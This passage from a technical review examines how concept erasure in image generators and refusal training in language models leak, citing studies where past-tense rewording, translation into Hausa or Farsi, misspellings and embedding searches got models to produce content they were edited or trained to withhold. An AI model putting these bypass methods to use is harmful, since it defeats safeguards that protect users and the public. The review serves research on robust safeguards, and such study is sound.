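For three of the methods, varied contexts improved both erasure and preservation, so the extra training didn't broaden the edit indiscriminately. However, as in Zheng and colleagues' cat experiment, all the test prompts still contain the celebrity's name, so they don't test descriptions that omit it.

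The closest test involves Mario, the video-game character. In one-fifth of the images, the prompt describes a short Italian plumber with a red hat, thick mustache and blue overalls, without naming him. Pham and colleagues report that the varied version of AP leaked less than the usual one here. But the test uses only one description, with 200 random seeds and related keywords, and that description mentions Nintendo and the Mushroom Kingdom, the setting of the Mario games. When they combined these results with those from prompts that name Mario, varied contexts helped ESD, AP and AGE but made UCE and ACE slightly worse. UCE's rating rose from 21.8% to 26.6%.

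Too much variation can make the edit worse. When "Henry Cavill" was erased with ESD, moderately complex contexts gave the best balance, and the most complex ones weakened the erasure. UCE has no training loop, so the variation comes from mixing a little of a related embedding, such as that of "a man", into the target's embedding. The standard mixture is 99.9% target. Reducing this to 80% cut resemblance to the erased celebrities only from 2.8% to 2.5%, but resemblance to the kept ones fell from 24.4% to 10.1%, because the edit had started to erase what all the celebrities have in common.

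### Training on the space between phrasings

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, a different group from the one behind *SPEED*, try to cover phrasings that aren't on any list. Their method, TICoE, starts with a bank of phrases written by GPT-5, such as "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". It turns each phrase into an embedding, eᵢ. At every training step, it erases a random blend:

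e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the blend always lies between the phrases in the bank. TICoE can also add a little random noise to the blend.

In the linear calculation, if every phrase in the bank receives the full edit, so does every blend of them. A real image network isn't linear, so TICoE has to train on the blends as well. The edit isn't guaranteed to reach phrases outside the region these blends cover. The sample phrases for "church" all contain the word "church", so a description of a building with a steeple, pews and an altar may lie well outside that region.

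TICoE also trains on pictures of the target, which the unedited model generates in advance. It processes them at several scales to help distinguish the target from things that look similar. The experiments in *Beyond Text Prompts* mostly used Stable Diffusion 1.5.

After erasing "gun", Li and colleagues tested ordinary prompts and two automated searches, one of them UDA, for prompts that bring guns back. They also tested harmless objects with a similar shape or context. Co-Erasing is an earlier method that uses both text and images.

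| Method | Guns, ordinary prompts | Guns, UDA search | Phones kept | Cameras kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 98.0% | 92.5% |
| ESD | 2% | 20% | 79.6% | 68.3% |
| UCE | 8% | 36% | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 10% | 53.1% | 39.7% |
| TICoE | 0% | 2% | 95.9% | 92.1% |

Co-Erasing, which uses images, blocked guns better than the text-only methods did, but it also removed most of the cameras. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to visual features that the reference images share with harmless objects. TICoE kept almost all the phones and cameras. After it erased "tench", a freshwater fish, goldfish remained recognizable in 96.3% of images, compared with 48.1% after Co-Erasing.

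The bank of phrases contributes more to TICoE's robustness than the processing of images at several scales. The UDA search succeeded in 38% of attempts without the bank and in 16% without the multi-scale processing. The success rate varied erratically with the bank's size, at 26% with 10 phrases, 12% with 20, 20% with 40 and 22% with 50. The 2% rate for the standard version may therefore be partly due to chance.

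Like Kong and Chaudhuri's search, these searches don't directly measure leaks through normal language. The closest thing to a synonym test is a set of sample images for the prompt "A futuristic plasma rifle." The images still showed something like a weapon with the text-only methods, but not with TICoE. That is encouraging, but it is only one prompt, and a rifle is a type of gun, so "rifle" isn't a true synonym for "gun."

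### Erasing the picture instead of the wording

If the model could no longer draw the concept at all, the wording of the prompt wouldn't matter. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works toward this by training on pairs of images. Each pair has a picture that shows the concept and an edited copy that removes it while keeping the rest of the scene as similar as possible. The copy is a realistic version of the scene when the concept is Van Gogh's style, and has a different, invented face when the concept is Taylor Swift.

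Let z be the encoded first picture, z′ its edited copy and ε some random noise. Training starts from a noisy version of the first picture, αz + σε, where α and σ set the amounts of picture and noise. A diffusion model normally learns to predict ε, which would lead it back to z. VisualErase changes the correct answer so that removing the predicted noise leads to z′ instead:

target = (αz + σε − αz′) / σ = ε + (α/σ)(z − z′)

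The second form shows that the target differs from the ordinary one only where the two encoded pictures differ. The model makes this prediction once with the picture's prompt and once with an empty prompt. Another term keeps the model's predictions for the edited copies close to those of the original model.

Xiang and colleagues tested VisualErase with ordinary prompts and seven attacks. One attack, TINA+, tries to make the model draw the erased concept without using any text. It recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% to 74% of attempts after earlier methods had erased it, but none of the seven attacks recovered the style after VisualErase. For Taylor Swift, the highest success rate was 8%, which Xiang and colleagues attributed to face detector errors.

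Training with the empty prompt was essential. TINA+ still succeeded in 66% of attempts after training with only the picture's own prompt, but in just 2% after training with only the empty prompt. An edit that depends on wording can therefore leave most of the model's ability to draw the concept intact, and a synonym or description could still trigger it.

Xiang and colleagues didn't test descriptions of the kind in EMMA. Their results make it likely that descriptions of Van Gogh's style would fail too, but the evidence that the edit spares harmless neighbors is weaker. They measured damage with 30,000 ordinary photo captions, on which the edited model did almost as well as the original. Li and colleagues point out that most such captions have little to do with the erased concept. An edit that works on pictures is most likely to damage things that look like what it erases, so a test after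 erasing Van Gogh should use captions that ask for Gauguin, Munch, or a thickly painted field of sunflowers with no artist named.

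## Misspellings, translations and inputs given as embeddings

A misspelled or translated word can mean the same thing as the original but enter the model as different subwords. Someone who has the weights can also skip text entirely and feed in embeddings that no text would produce. Few experiments have measured whether an edit fitted to English template sentences also affects these inputs. The most controlled test across sentences and languages is the cat-to-dog edit that Zheng and colleagues published in November 2026.

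### Training on the model's own unfinished pictures

Many fine-tuning methods train on unfinished pictures from the original model's drawing process. Once the edit changes what the model draws, though, the model passes through pictures that never came up in training, and Zheng and colleagues argue that this is why erasure stays incomplete. Their method, OPSD-Erase (the letters stand for "on-policy self-distillation"), trains on pictures that the edited model produces itself:

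1. The edited model, as it stands at that point in training, draws "a photo of a cat" from random noise in ten steps. The procedure stores every unfinished picture.
2. For each stored picture, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the next step it would take if the prompt were "a photo of a dog".
3. The training adjusts the edited model so that its own next step for the cat prompt comes closer to that dog step. Then the cycle starts again with new drawings.

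Let x₀, x₁ and so on be the stored pictures, c the cat prompt and r the dog prompt. Write μ(x, r) for the picture that the original model produces one step after x, and μ′ for the edited model's version. The training minimizes:

½‖μ′(x₀, c) − μ(x₀, r)‖² + ½‖μ′(x₁, c) − μ(x₁, r)‖² + …

For unrelated prompts, r equals c, so the loss keeps the edited model close to the original. Training changes only small adapters in the attention layers. Repeated drawing makes the method slower than training on a fixed set of pictures.

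To check their explanation, Zheng and colleagues measured the gap between the edited model's step and the dog step throughout the drawing process. With CA (Concept Ablation), which trains on a fixed set of pictures from the original model, the gap grew as the drawing moved away from what the original model would have drawn. With UCE and SPM it was substantial throughout, and with OPSD-Erase it stayed small. But OPSD-Erase directly minimizes this gap, so a small gap mainly confirms that the training worked. The gap also doesn't predict leaks very well, since CA leaked on only 1% of reworded prompts despite its growing gap.

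### When reworded prompts leak less

In the table, matched prompts follow the training templates, and reworded prompts use new sentences. For Z-Image, half of the reworded prompts are in Chinese. A vision-language model judged whether each picture contained a cat. DVE (Differential Vector Erasure) needs no training.

| Generator | Edit | Cats, matched prompts | Cats, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
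| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 96% | 99% |
| | UCE | 54% | 38% |
| | SPM | 39% | 38% |
| | CA | 8% | 1% |
| | OPSD-Erase | 0% | 1% |
| Z-Image | none | 100% | 100% |
| | DVE | 20% | 16% |
| | ESD-style | 14% | 52% |
| | OPSD-Erase | 0% | 0.5% |

Only the ESD-style edit leaked much more on reworded prompts than on matched ones. UCE leaked less, with a residual rate of 38% on reworded prompts and 56% on matched prompts. Each set had 100 prompts for Stable Diffusion, so if each prompt produced one picture, a difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. CA's drop from 8% on matched prompts to 1% on reworded ones would be about as rare. The differences for SPM and DVE are too small to distinguish from chance.

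These results show that leaks don't always grow with rewording. A "reworded" prompt here is one far from the training templates, but it may not be far from the edit. UCE normally calculates its edit from the embedding of a name, not from template sentences, so "a photo of a cat" needn't be any closer to the edit than "I spotted a cat near a window". Leakage should depend on where the vector for "cat" ends up after the text encoder has mixed in the surrounding words, and a new sentence can move it toward the edited direction or away from it. Leaks increased with distance in SEE and EMMA, but those benchmarks added attributes or removed the name, while the English prompts in this test kept the name and changed the rest of the sentence.

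The comparison covers only one pair of concepts. Zheng and colleagues also erased ten concepts together, including bananas (replaced with apples) and umbrellas (replaced with swords). OPSD-Erase left none of the ten, while the ESD-style edit left between 3% and 50%, depending on the concept. Zheng and colleagues don't report separate rates for matched and reworded prompts in that experiment.

The test also included no neighboring inputs. Zheng and colleagues measured general damage with FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. On Stable Diffusion, FID rose from 27.2 to 27.8 with OPSD-Erase and to 30.4 with CA, so CA's low leak rate came with more damage. Neither score measures the effect on lynxes, foxes or wolves specifically.

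### Chinese prompts after English training

The OPSD-Erase paper doesn't report English and Chinese results separately in either the main results or the appendix, but the totals limit what the Chinese leak rates could be. Each language had 100 reworded prompts. OPSD-Erase leaked once in total, so at most one Chinese prompt leaked, even though all the training prompts were in English. DVE leaked 32 times, so its Chinese rate is at most 32%. The ESD-style edit leaked 104 times, so its Chinese rate could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

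Zheng and colleagues don't investigate why OPSD-Erase carried over. Z-Image accepts prompts in both languages, so its text encoder probably gives 猫 and "cat" similar representations, and an edit to one then affects the other. That can't be the whole explanation if most of the ESD-style edit's leaks were in Chinese, because that edit used the same encoder.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't serve as a comparison because it doesn't support Chinese prompts, so any low leak rate would reflect a low base rate. Chinese is also probably one of the languages Z-Image handles best, so the result may not hold for a language its encoder only partly supports.

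### Misspellings

A text encoder first looks up a stored vector for each subword. It might split "catt" into "cat" and "t", or into "ca" and "tt", and the vectors for these pieces needn't resemble the one for "cat". The encoder's layers then combine the pieces. If the misspelling was common enough in the training captions, the result can still end up close to the embedding of "cat". If it doesn't, the unedited model won't draw a cat either, so the redaction doesn't need to cover that misspelling. It needs to cover only misspellings that start out different from the original word and end up similar to it. An edit to the stored vectors is likely to miss these, while an edit to a later stage may catch them.

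Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) tested misspellings in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the paper that introduced CA. They erased four characters, including Grumpy Cat and R2D2, and the styles of four artists. For each target, they trained either the text embedding of the name, the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, or the whole image network. They then tried prompts with small spelling mistakes from which the original model could still generate the target.

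For correctly spelled names, training only the embedding worked at least as well as training the cross-attention layers, and it did slightly less harm to related concepts. But it was less robust to misspellings. One wrong letter could bring the character back, while the cross-attention edit still worked. An owner who tested only the correct spelling would therefore have preferred the embedding edit. Kumari and colleagues show these results in charts and sample images but don't print leak rates.

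An edit inside the text encoder can also survive misspellings if it changes more than the stored vectors. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes one such edit, DiffQuickFix, which usually withstood deliberate typos and paraphrases written by ChatGPT. The evidence is sample images for Van Gogh and the Eiffel Tower. The closest thing to a measured rate for misspellings is EMMA's test of prefixed names, such as "cutecat", which leaked about as much as the plain names. But a prefix leaves the name's letters intact, so it is probably an easier test than a typo.

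Other inputs are far from the original name but still produce the content. After erasing Van Gogh's style, Kumari and colleagues could still generate one of his best-known paintings by prompting with its title. Erasing the title separately fixed that case, but an owner has to find each such prompt first.

### What a search over embeddings shows

Someone who has an edited model's weights can find such inputs without guessing words. They can use example pictures of the erased concept to search for an input vector that makes the model generate it, while leaving the weights unchanged. Kong and Chaudhuri's search could only choose words from a dictionary, but this kind of search can find vectors that don't match any word.

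In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Unlearn in Context*, tried such a search on seven methods, including Selective Amnesia, another fine-tuning method. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the ten easily recognized ImageNet classes, and counted an image as correct if a classifier's top guess matched the object. When given an object's name, the unedited model drew the right object in 77.9% of images.

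| Method | Erased name | After the search | Search result as a share of the unedited rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 77% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 76% |
| CA | 0.04% | 45.5% | 58% |
| FMN | 3.9% | 44.6% | 57% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 52% |

The other two methods steer the drawing process without changing the weights. For both, the search restored the objects to about the unedited model's rate. When the same team erased Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the search raised average recognition across the seven methods from 8% to 67%.

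Because the search uses pictures of the concept, it might be teaching the model something new instead of finding what was already there. To check this, Pham and colleagues searched for concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data. They also trained two small generators on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second generator's training data. The search worked much worse when the model hadn't learned the concept, so a high success rate is good evidence that an edited model can still draw what its owner tried to erase.

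An embedding search may find a vector that doesn't correspond to any text, so people may not be able to get the content by typing. A company that accepts only typed prompts is therefore much less exposed than one that publishes its weights. Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who uses text alone, and they report no embedding search against OPSD-Erase.

A failed search is also weaker evidence than a successful one. For FMN, the search recovered parachutes in 93.4% of images but never recovered churches or English springers. FMN may have removed those two concepts, or a better search might recover them.

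*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* distinguishes two ways an edit can work. "Guidance-based avoidance" steers the model away from the content when a prompt describes it, but another kind of input could still lead the model to draw it. "Destruction-based removal" damages the model's ability to draw the content. Only removal would protect against every kind of input, including unanticipated ones. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that most early methods relied largely on avoidance.

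An edit can also remove only part of a concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, describes edits that removed only an object's distinctive details, such as the crosses on churches. This may partly explain why the search recovered churches in 87.4% of images after ESD had reduced them to 0.8%.

Trying the recovered vector in the original model can reveal more about what an edit did. Pham and colleagues found that vectors learned from models with Van Gogh's style erased also produced the style in the original model, so they must lead to the style by a route that the edit didn't change. In contrast, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, found that when edits were confined to the cross-attention layers, the recovered vectors produced the concept only in the edited model, as if the edit had changed which vectors lead to the concept.

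### How far an erasure reaches among embeddings

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how similar a vector has to be to the erased one for the edit to cover it. For each of five concepts, they ran a search on the original Stable Diffusion and saved vectors from the later stages of the search. All the saved vectors produced the concept. When they erased one with CA, the others, whose cosine similarities to it ranged from 0.6 to 1, also stopped working. They then searched the edited model and found new vectors that brought the concept back. These had similarities of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the old ones.

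From this, Nguyen and colleagues propose a radius of about 0.6. The edit worked on vectors at 0.6 and above but failed on some at 0.3 to 0.4. They had no vectors in between, so the boundary could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It may also differ by direction, because the saved vectors all came from successive stages of a search and may have differed in only a few ways. The figure applies to vectors at the input of the text encoder, so it isn't comparable with CLIP similarities between whole prompts.

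If each erasure covers only part of a concept, several together might cover all of it. Nguyen and colleagues alternated between searching and erasing, and compared each later vector they found with the space spanned by the first few. With three or more vectors in the span, the average cosine between a later vector and its projection onto that space exceeded 0.6. It would be about 0.06 for random 768-dimensional vectors, so the recovered vectors have a lot in common.

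Leaks fell sharply once the third vector was erased. With the first two vectors erased together, a new search still succeeded in 85.3% of attempts, but with the first three erased, it succeeded in only 3.2%. UnlearnDiff, which searches for typed prompts, succeeded in 1.5% of attempts after the three-vector edit.

### Training against the search

AdvUnlearn makes this kind of search part of training. It alternates between finding inputs that still bring back the erased concept and adjusting the text encoder so that those inputs no longer do so, while harmless prompts keep their usual output.

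The search stage takes a lot of compute because judging an input accurately requires testing it on pictures at many noise levels. AdvUnlearn saves time by testing one random picture and noise level at each step. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared this shortcut with a fuller search on partly edited models. The shortcut found inputs whose images matched the erased concept less well. An edit trained on such inputs may miss other parts of the concept.

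Yin and colleagues' own method, S-GRACE, uses a search that takes even less computation but rewards it for staying close to the concept's original meaning. When they erased nudity, the UnlearnDiff attack succeeded in 12.7% of attempts with the reward and 73.9% without it. Making the reward five times as strong raised the rate to 37.3%, perhaps because the search then stayed too close to what the edit already covered.

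Doubling the edit's training inputs from 8 to 16 lowered the attack success rate only slightly, to 12.0%, and raised FID from 15.0 to 16.0. Yin and colleagues explain that the extra inputs cover more of the target but also distort more of what surrounds it. In two other variants, they removed either the term that keeps harmless prompts unchanged or the term that steers the target toward a similar replacement. The attack then never succeeded, but FID rose to about 90 and the model could no longer draw coherent images, so an attack success rate of zero means little without a measure of image quality.

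### Making two kinds of prompt indistinguishable

*TEA* (Text Encoder Alignment) also changes only the text encoder, but it trains on pairs of prompts instead of searching for attacks. In each pair, one prompt asks for the unwanted content and the other describes the same scene without it. A second network, the discriminator, learns to use the embeddings to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable to it. A separate loss keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts near their original values. With 250 pairs, training takes about five seconds.

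The image network stays frozen and receives nothing but embeddings, so it can't treat two groups of prompts differently if their embeddings are the same. The paper turns this into a bound. Let R be the probability that a prompt from the unwanted group produces the content, and R₀ the probability for the harmless group. Then:

R ≤ R₀ + D

D is the largest difference between the share of the unwanted group and the share of the harmless group that any classifier from a suitable class can flag. If the best classifier flags 60% of the unwanted group and 50% of the harmless one, the content can appear at most 10 percentage points more often in the unwanted group. The bound applies only to prompts drawn from those two groups, so it doesn't cover a translation, a description or the result of a search unless the unwanted group already includes inputs of that kind.

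The method aligns the embeddings of every word in the prompt, not only those that name the content. MACE's developers had found that the embeddings of the other words also carry information about the content. Attacks succeeded in 11.8% of attempts on average when the training aligned only the words that named the content, and in 1.1% when it aligned every word. Aligning only the naming words did less damage to ordinary images.

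This is fairly pure avoidance, because the image network never changes and could still draw the content from an embedding that reached it by another route.

### Erasing a subspace

SuMa (Subspace Mapping) applies Nguyen and colleagues' finding that several vectors can cover a concept that a single vector can't. It repeats the cycle of searching and erasing to collect vectors that produce the target, and these vectors define a target subspace. Early in each search, it also saves a vector that produces something more general, such as a generic cat instead of Grumpy Cat. The saved vectors define a reference subspace. SuMa then trains the cross-attention layers so that their outputs for the target vectors match the projections of those outputs onto the reference subspace. It combines this objective with CA's usual loss.

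As in Bui and colleagues' experiments, the closeness of the replacement affects both leaks and damage. For three objects (English springers, garbage trucks and golf balls), with reference vectors from step 30 of the search, a new embedding search succeeded in 9% of attempts and FID was 19.1. With vectors from step 70, which were much closer to the target, FID improved to 17.3 but the new search succeeded in 56% of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues chose step 50 as a compromise.

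### Leaks and image quality side by side

The next table combines results from two studies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score measures how well images match ordinary captions, and higher is better. STEREO is an earlier method that also erases several recovered vectors together, but it pushes the model away from them without giving it a nearby replacement. A dash means the study gives no figure.

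| Study and target | Edit | Success of prompt searches | Success of embedding search | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TEA*, sexual content | none | 92.6% | – | – | 31.5 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | – | 14.4 | 29.2 |
| | TEA | 1.1% | – | 14.0 | 30.7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, three objects | none | 74% | 84% | 17.0 | 33 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 18% | 76% | 18.5 | 30 |
| | STEREO | 5% | 5% | 27.3 | 30 |
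| | SuMa | 8% | 12% | 18.3 | 31 |

FID values are comparable only within a study, because the two studies seem to use different reference images. TEA blocks about as many attacks as AdvUnlearn and does a little less damage. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer generator, TEA lowered the average attack success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%, but more attacks got through than on the older model.

For objects, AdvUnlearn stops most searches for typed prompts, but an embedding search succeeds almost as often as it does on the unedited model. STEREO stops both kinds of search but greatly reduces image quality. SuMa is nearly as robust and reduces image quality much less, although it did less well on characters such as Mickey Mouse, where the embedding search succeeded in 17% of attempts and FID rose to 22.3. Nguyen and colleagues designed SuMa for narrow targets and note that it works less well on unsafe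 content. The experiments in *TEA* don't include Pham and colleagues' embedding search, and Yin and colleagues say that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to it.

Results also depend on how researchers run the prompt search. Against models edited with AdvUnlearn, prompts from the P4D attack produced sexual content in 1.1% of attempts in *TEA* and 19.7% in Yin and colleagues' tests. *TEA* used a ready-made collection of attack prompts, while Yin and colleagues probably optimized new prompts against each edited model, which is a harder test. They also set a lower threshold for detecting nudity, which would raise the rate.

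FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions are weak evidence of how an edit affects neighboring concepts. *TEA* tests this more directly by erasing ten celebrities at once. A face classifier then recognized the erased celebrities in under 1% of images, while its recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%. AdvUnlearn scores well on ordinary captions in the table above, but it considerably degraded images of similar objects in Amara and colleagues' benchmark.

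An edit that resists attacks can still miss ordinary synonyms. In the same benchmark, the word "kitten" usually bypassed AdvUnlearn's "cat" edit.

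## Refusals in language models when tense or language changes

Refusal training is a form of redaction that replaces a model's answer with a refusal. Like the image edits, it starts from a limited set of examples, and a model may refuse a request in one wording but answer it in another. Changing a request's tense or language is a good test of how far the training generalizes, because a careful translation keeps the request's meaning and a change of tense keeps most of it.

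### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one as a question about what people did in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings per request and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one answer unsafe. The table gives the results for seven of the ten models they tested. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

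| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 tries | Future tense, up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

For GPT-4o, most of the increase came from a single past-tense rewording, which succeeded for 57% of the requests. The other 19 tries added 31 percentage points. If every request had the same 57% chance on each try, at least one of the 20 tries would almost certainly succeed for every request, so for some requests nearly every rewording must fail.

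Besides changing the tense, the past-tense rewordings turned commands into questions, and requests for a finished product, such as a tutorial, into requests for information. The future-tense rewordings presumably made the same changes, and they had the same number of tries, so comparing the two tenses better isolates the effect of tense. The difference is 27 points for GPT-4o, 48 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 4 for R2D2, a model with extra training against automatically generated attack strings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no test with 20 present-tense questions, which would show how much rewording achieves without a change of tense.

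With a stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, GPT-4o's rates of unsafe answers were 65% for the past tense and 47% for the future tense. The size of the gap therefore depends on what counts as an unsafe answer, but the past-tense rate is still higher.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons the future tense worked less well. The refusal examples may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events. Alternatively, the models may treat questions about the future as more dangerous and questions about the past as harmless history.

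The results for o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers, fit the second reason. In successful attacks, the summary of its reasoning mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical. Many of its answers were too general to help an attacker much, so the 78% success rate probably overstates the danger. OpenAI's separate input filter for the o1 models blocked 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

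Individual words seem to matter as well. For most models, the attack worked on nearly all requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think requests in the second group contain words that are more conspicuous and often enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

### What the repair cost

To close the gap, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They mixed in varying numbers of ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing too much. The number of refusals stayed at 394, so their share of the data gives the approximate number of ordinary conversations. They measured over-refusal as the share of 100 harmless requests on similar subjects that the model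 refused.

| Refusals as a share of the added data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests that weren't in the training data. With 50 test requests, 24% is 12 leaks and 2% is one. Once the training included the past tense, refusals carried over well from one subject to another. The original refusal training had generalized broadly across subjects but only narrowly across tenses.

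The ordinary conversations acted much like the protected inputs in the linear calculation for image generators, limiting how much the 394 refusals affected harmless requests. Reducing the conversations from 7,500 to 900 while keeping the same refusals nearly tripled over-refusal and prevented no more leaks, since none remained.

The best mixture depends on how the owner weighs a leak against a wrong refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the 2% mixture has fewer leaks and fewer wrong refusals than Llama-3 8B, which leaked on 27% of requests and refused 19% of the harmless ones. They also expect more data to improve the balance.

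The over-refusal test may miss the worst spillover. Harmless questions about the past, such as a student's question about a historical crime, are the closest neighbors of the new training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion don't report how often the repaired models refused such questions, or whether the repair reduced harmful answers to requests in the future tense.

A more systematic test would vary the distance between the harmless request and the trigger. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method in which a language model rewrites the triggering text at three levels of change. The first level changes the wording but keeps every entity, event and action, the second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number. Comparing refusal rates across the levels shows how quickly over-refusal declines as the meaning changes.

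### Tests on newer models

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested tense and language together on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 harmful requests about problems familiar in Nigeria, including local fraud schemes, exam cheating and tampering with utility meters. Native speakers wrote the versions in Hausa, a West African language with relatively little training data. Each model responded to each version once. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, calculated from the safety rates in the paper.

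| Model and language | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 38% | 83% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1, Hausa | 70% | 85% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 73% | 92% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hausa | 67% | 83% | 52% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, English | 60% | 85% | 43% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, Hausa | 52% | 78% | 23% |
| Average | 60.0% | 84.4% | 42.8% |

The past tense raised the rate in all six rows, but changing the language had no consistent effect. In the present tense, Hausa raised GPT-5.1's rate by 32 points and slightly lowered the other two models' rates. The effects of tense and language also weren't additive. In the past tense, Hausa raised GPT-5.1's rate by only 2 points, probably because most of the past-tense requests already worked in English.

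The 84.4% is not directly comparable to GPT-4o's 88% in the 2024 study, because GPT-4o refused almost every direct request, while these models answered 60% of theirs. Some of the new requests are also on milder subjects, and it is debatable whether all of them belong in the intended scope. For example, a teacher might have a good reason to ask how students cheated on exams five years ago.

The future tense lowered the rate here but raised it in 2024. The 20 tries and the switch from commands to questions may explain the earlier increase.

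Said and Sani used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Human experts checked 270 of its verdicts and disagreed with 36. In 26 of those 36 cases, the judge had missed something harmful, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

In tests of newer models in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), persuasive rewordings succeeded on a single try 0.42% of the time on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. These low rates are encouraging, but they measure persuasion, so they don't show whether the tense gap has closed. Image generators can have this gap too. In *PAST2HARM* (2026), past-tense rewordings raised the attack success rate on SDXL, an openly available image generator, from 31% to 88%.

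### DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese, Korean and Farsi

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, in January 2025. It declined to discuss many political subjects that other models would discuss. In May 2025, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, published a test of whether these refusals survive translation. They collected their English questions in four steps:

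1. They took 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, from an archive kept by the news organization China Digital Times, and used its material to define 96 sensitive categories.
2. They gathered questions on these subjects from Twitter and Reddit, and had GPT-4o write another 1,164.
3. They removed every question that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or Llama-3 8B flagged as unsafe, so that ordinary safety training wouldn't explain the refusals.
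4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the 10,030 that it refused.

"Refused" here includes evasive answers as well as explicit refusals. R1 skipped its reasoning in all the English cases. In 97.3% of them, it gave a stock answer praising China that didn't address the question, and in the other 2.7% it explicitly declined.

GPT-4o then translated all 10,030 questions into Chinese, Korean and Farsi, and GPT-4.1 judged R1's answers. R1 refused 99.57% of the questions in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. About 3,900 questions that R1 had refused in English got an ordinary answer in Farsi. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect how much attention each language received during training. The refusal rate would also fall if translation lost the sensitive point of a question.

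The fourth step guarantees an English rate of 100%. If R1's answers vary from one try to the next, any second test would give a lower rate, even in English. This effect is probably small, because the Chinese rate hardly fell. R1 also refused more than 90% of questions in 86 of the 96 categories when Naseh and colleagues gave it a new set of 2,880 English questions.

The method can't find questions that R1 refuses only in Chinese. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) suggests that this is a real omission. On a broad set of prompts, DeepSeek refused at almost the same rate in English (2.5%) and Chinese (2.7%), but the refusals covered different subjects. It refused more often in English when prompts concerned free speech and liberalism in China, and more often in Chinese when they concerned subjects such as suffering under communist rule.

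R1's refusals also depended on the task. Naseh and colleagues found none when they asked it to summarize or translate the deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, although it refused direct questions about the same events.

We can't say how many of these gaps are leaks, because outsiders don't know what scope DeepSeek intended. It may have wanted the refusals to cover every language, or it may have cared mainly about users in China.

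### Models trained on R1's answers

DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1, using about 800,000 samples. These models refused only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 questions. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, refused 13.4%.

Small models can easily learn such refusals. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then refused 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. The refusals also spread to other sensitive subjects, and the model skipped its reasoning more often on ordinary science questions. DeepSeek's distillation data therefore probably contained very few political refusals.

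In this test, using the same replacement answer in every example increased refusals more than varying the prompts did. With ten examples, R1's stock answers led to refusals on 82.0% of the Taiwan questions, while a fixed sentence declining to answer led to refusals on 98.5%. Choosing questions from ten different subtopics raised the rate for stock answers only to 84.5%.

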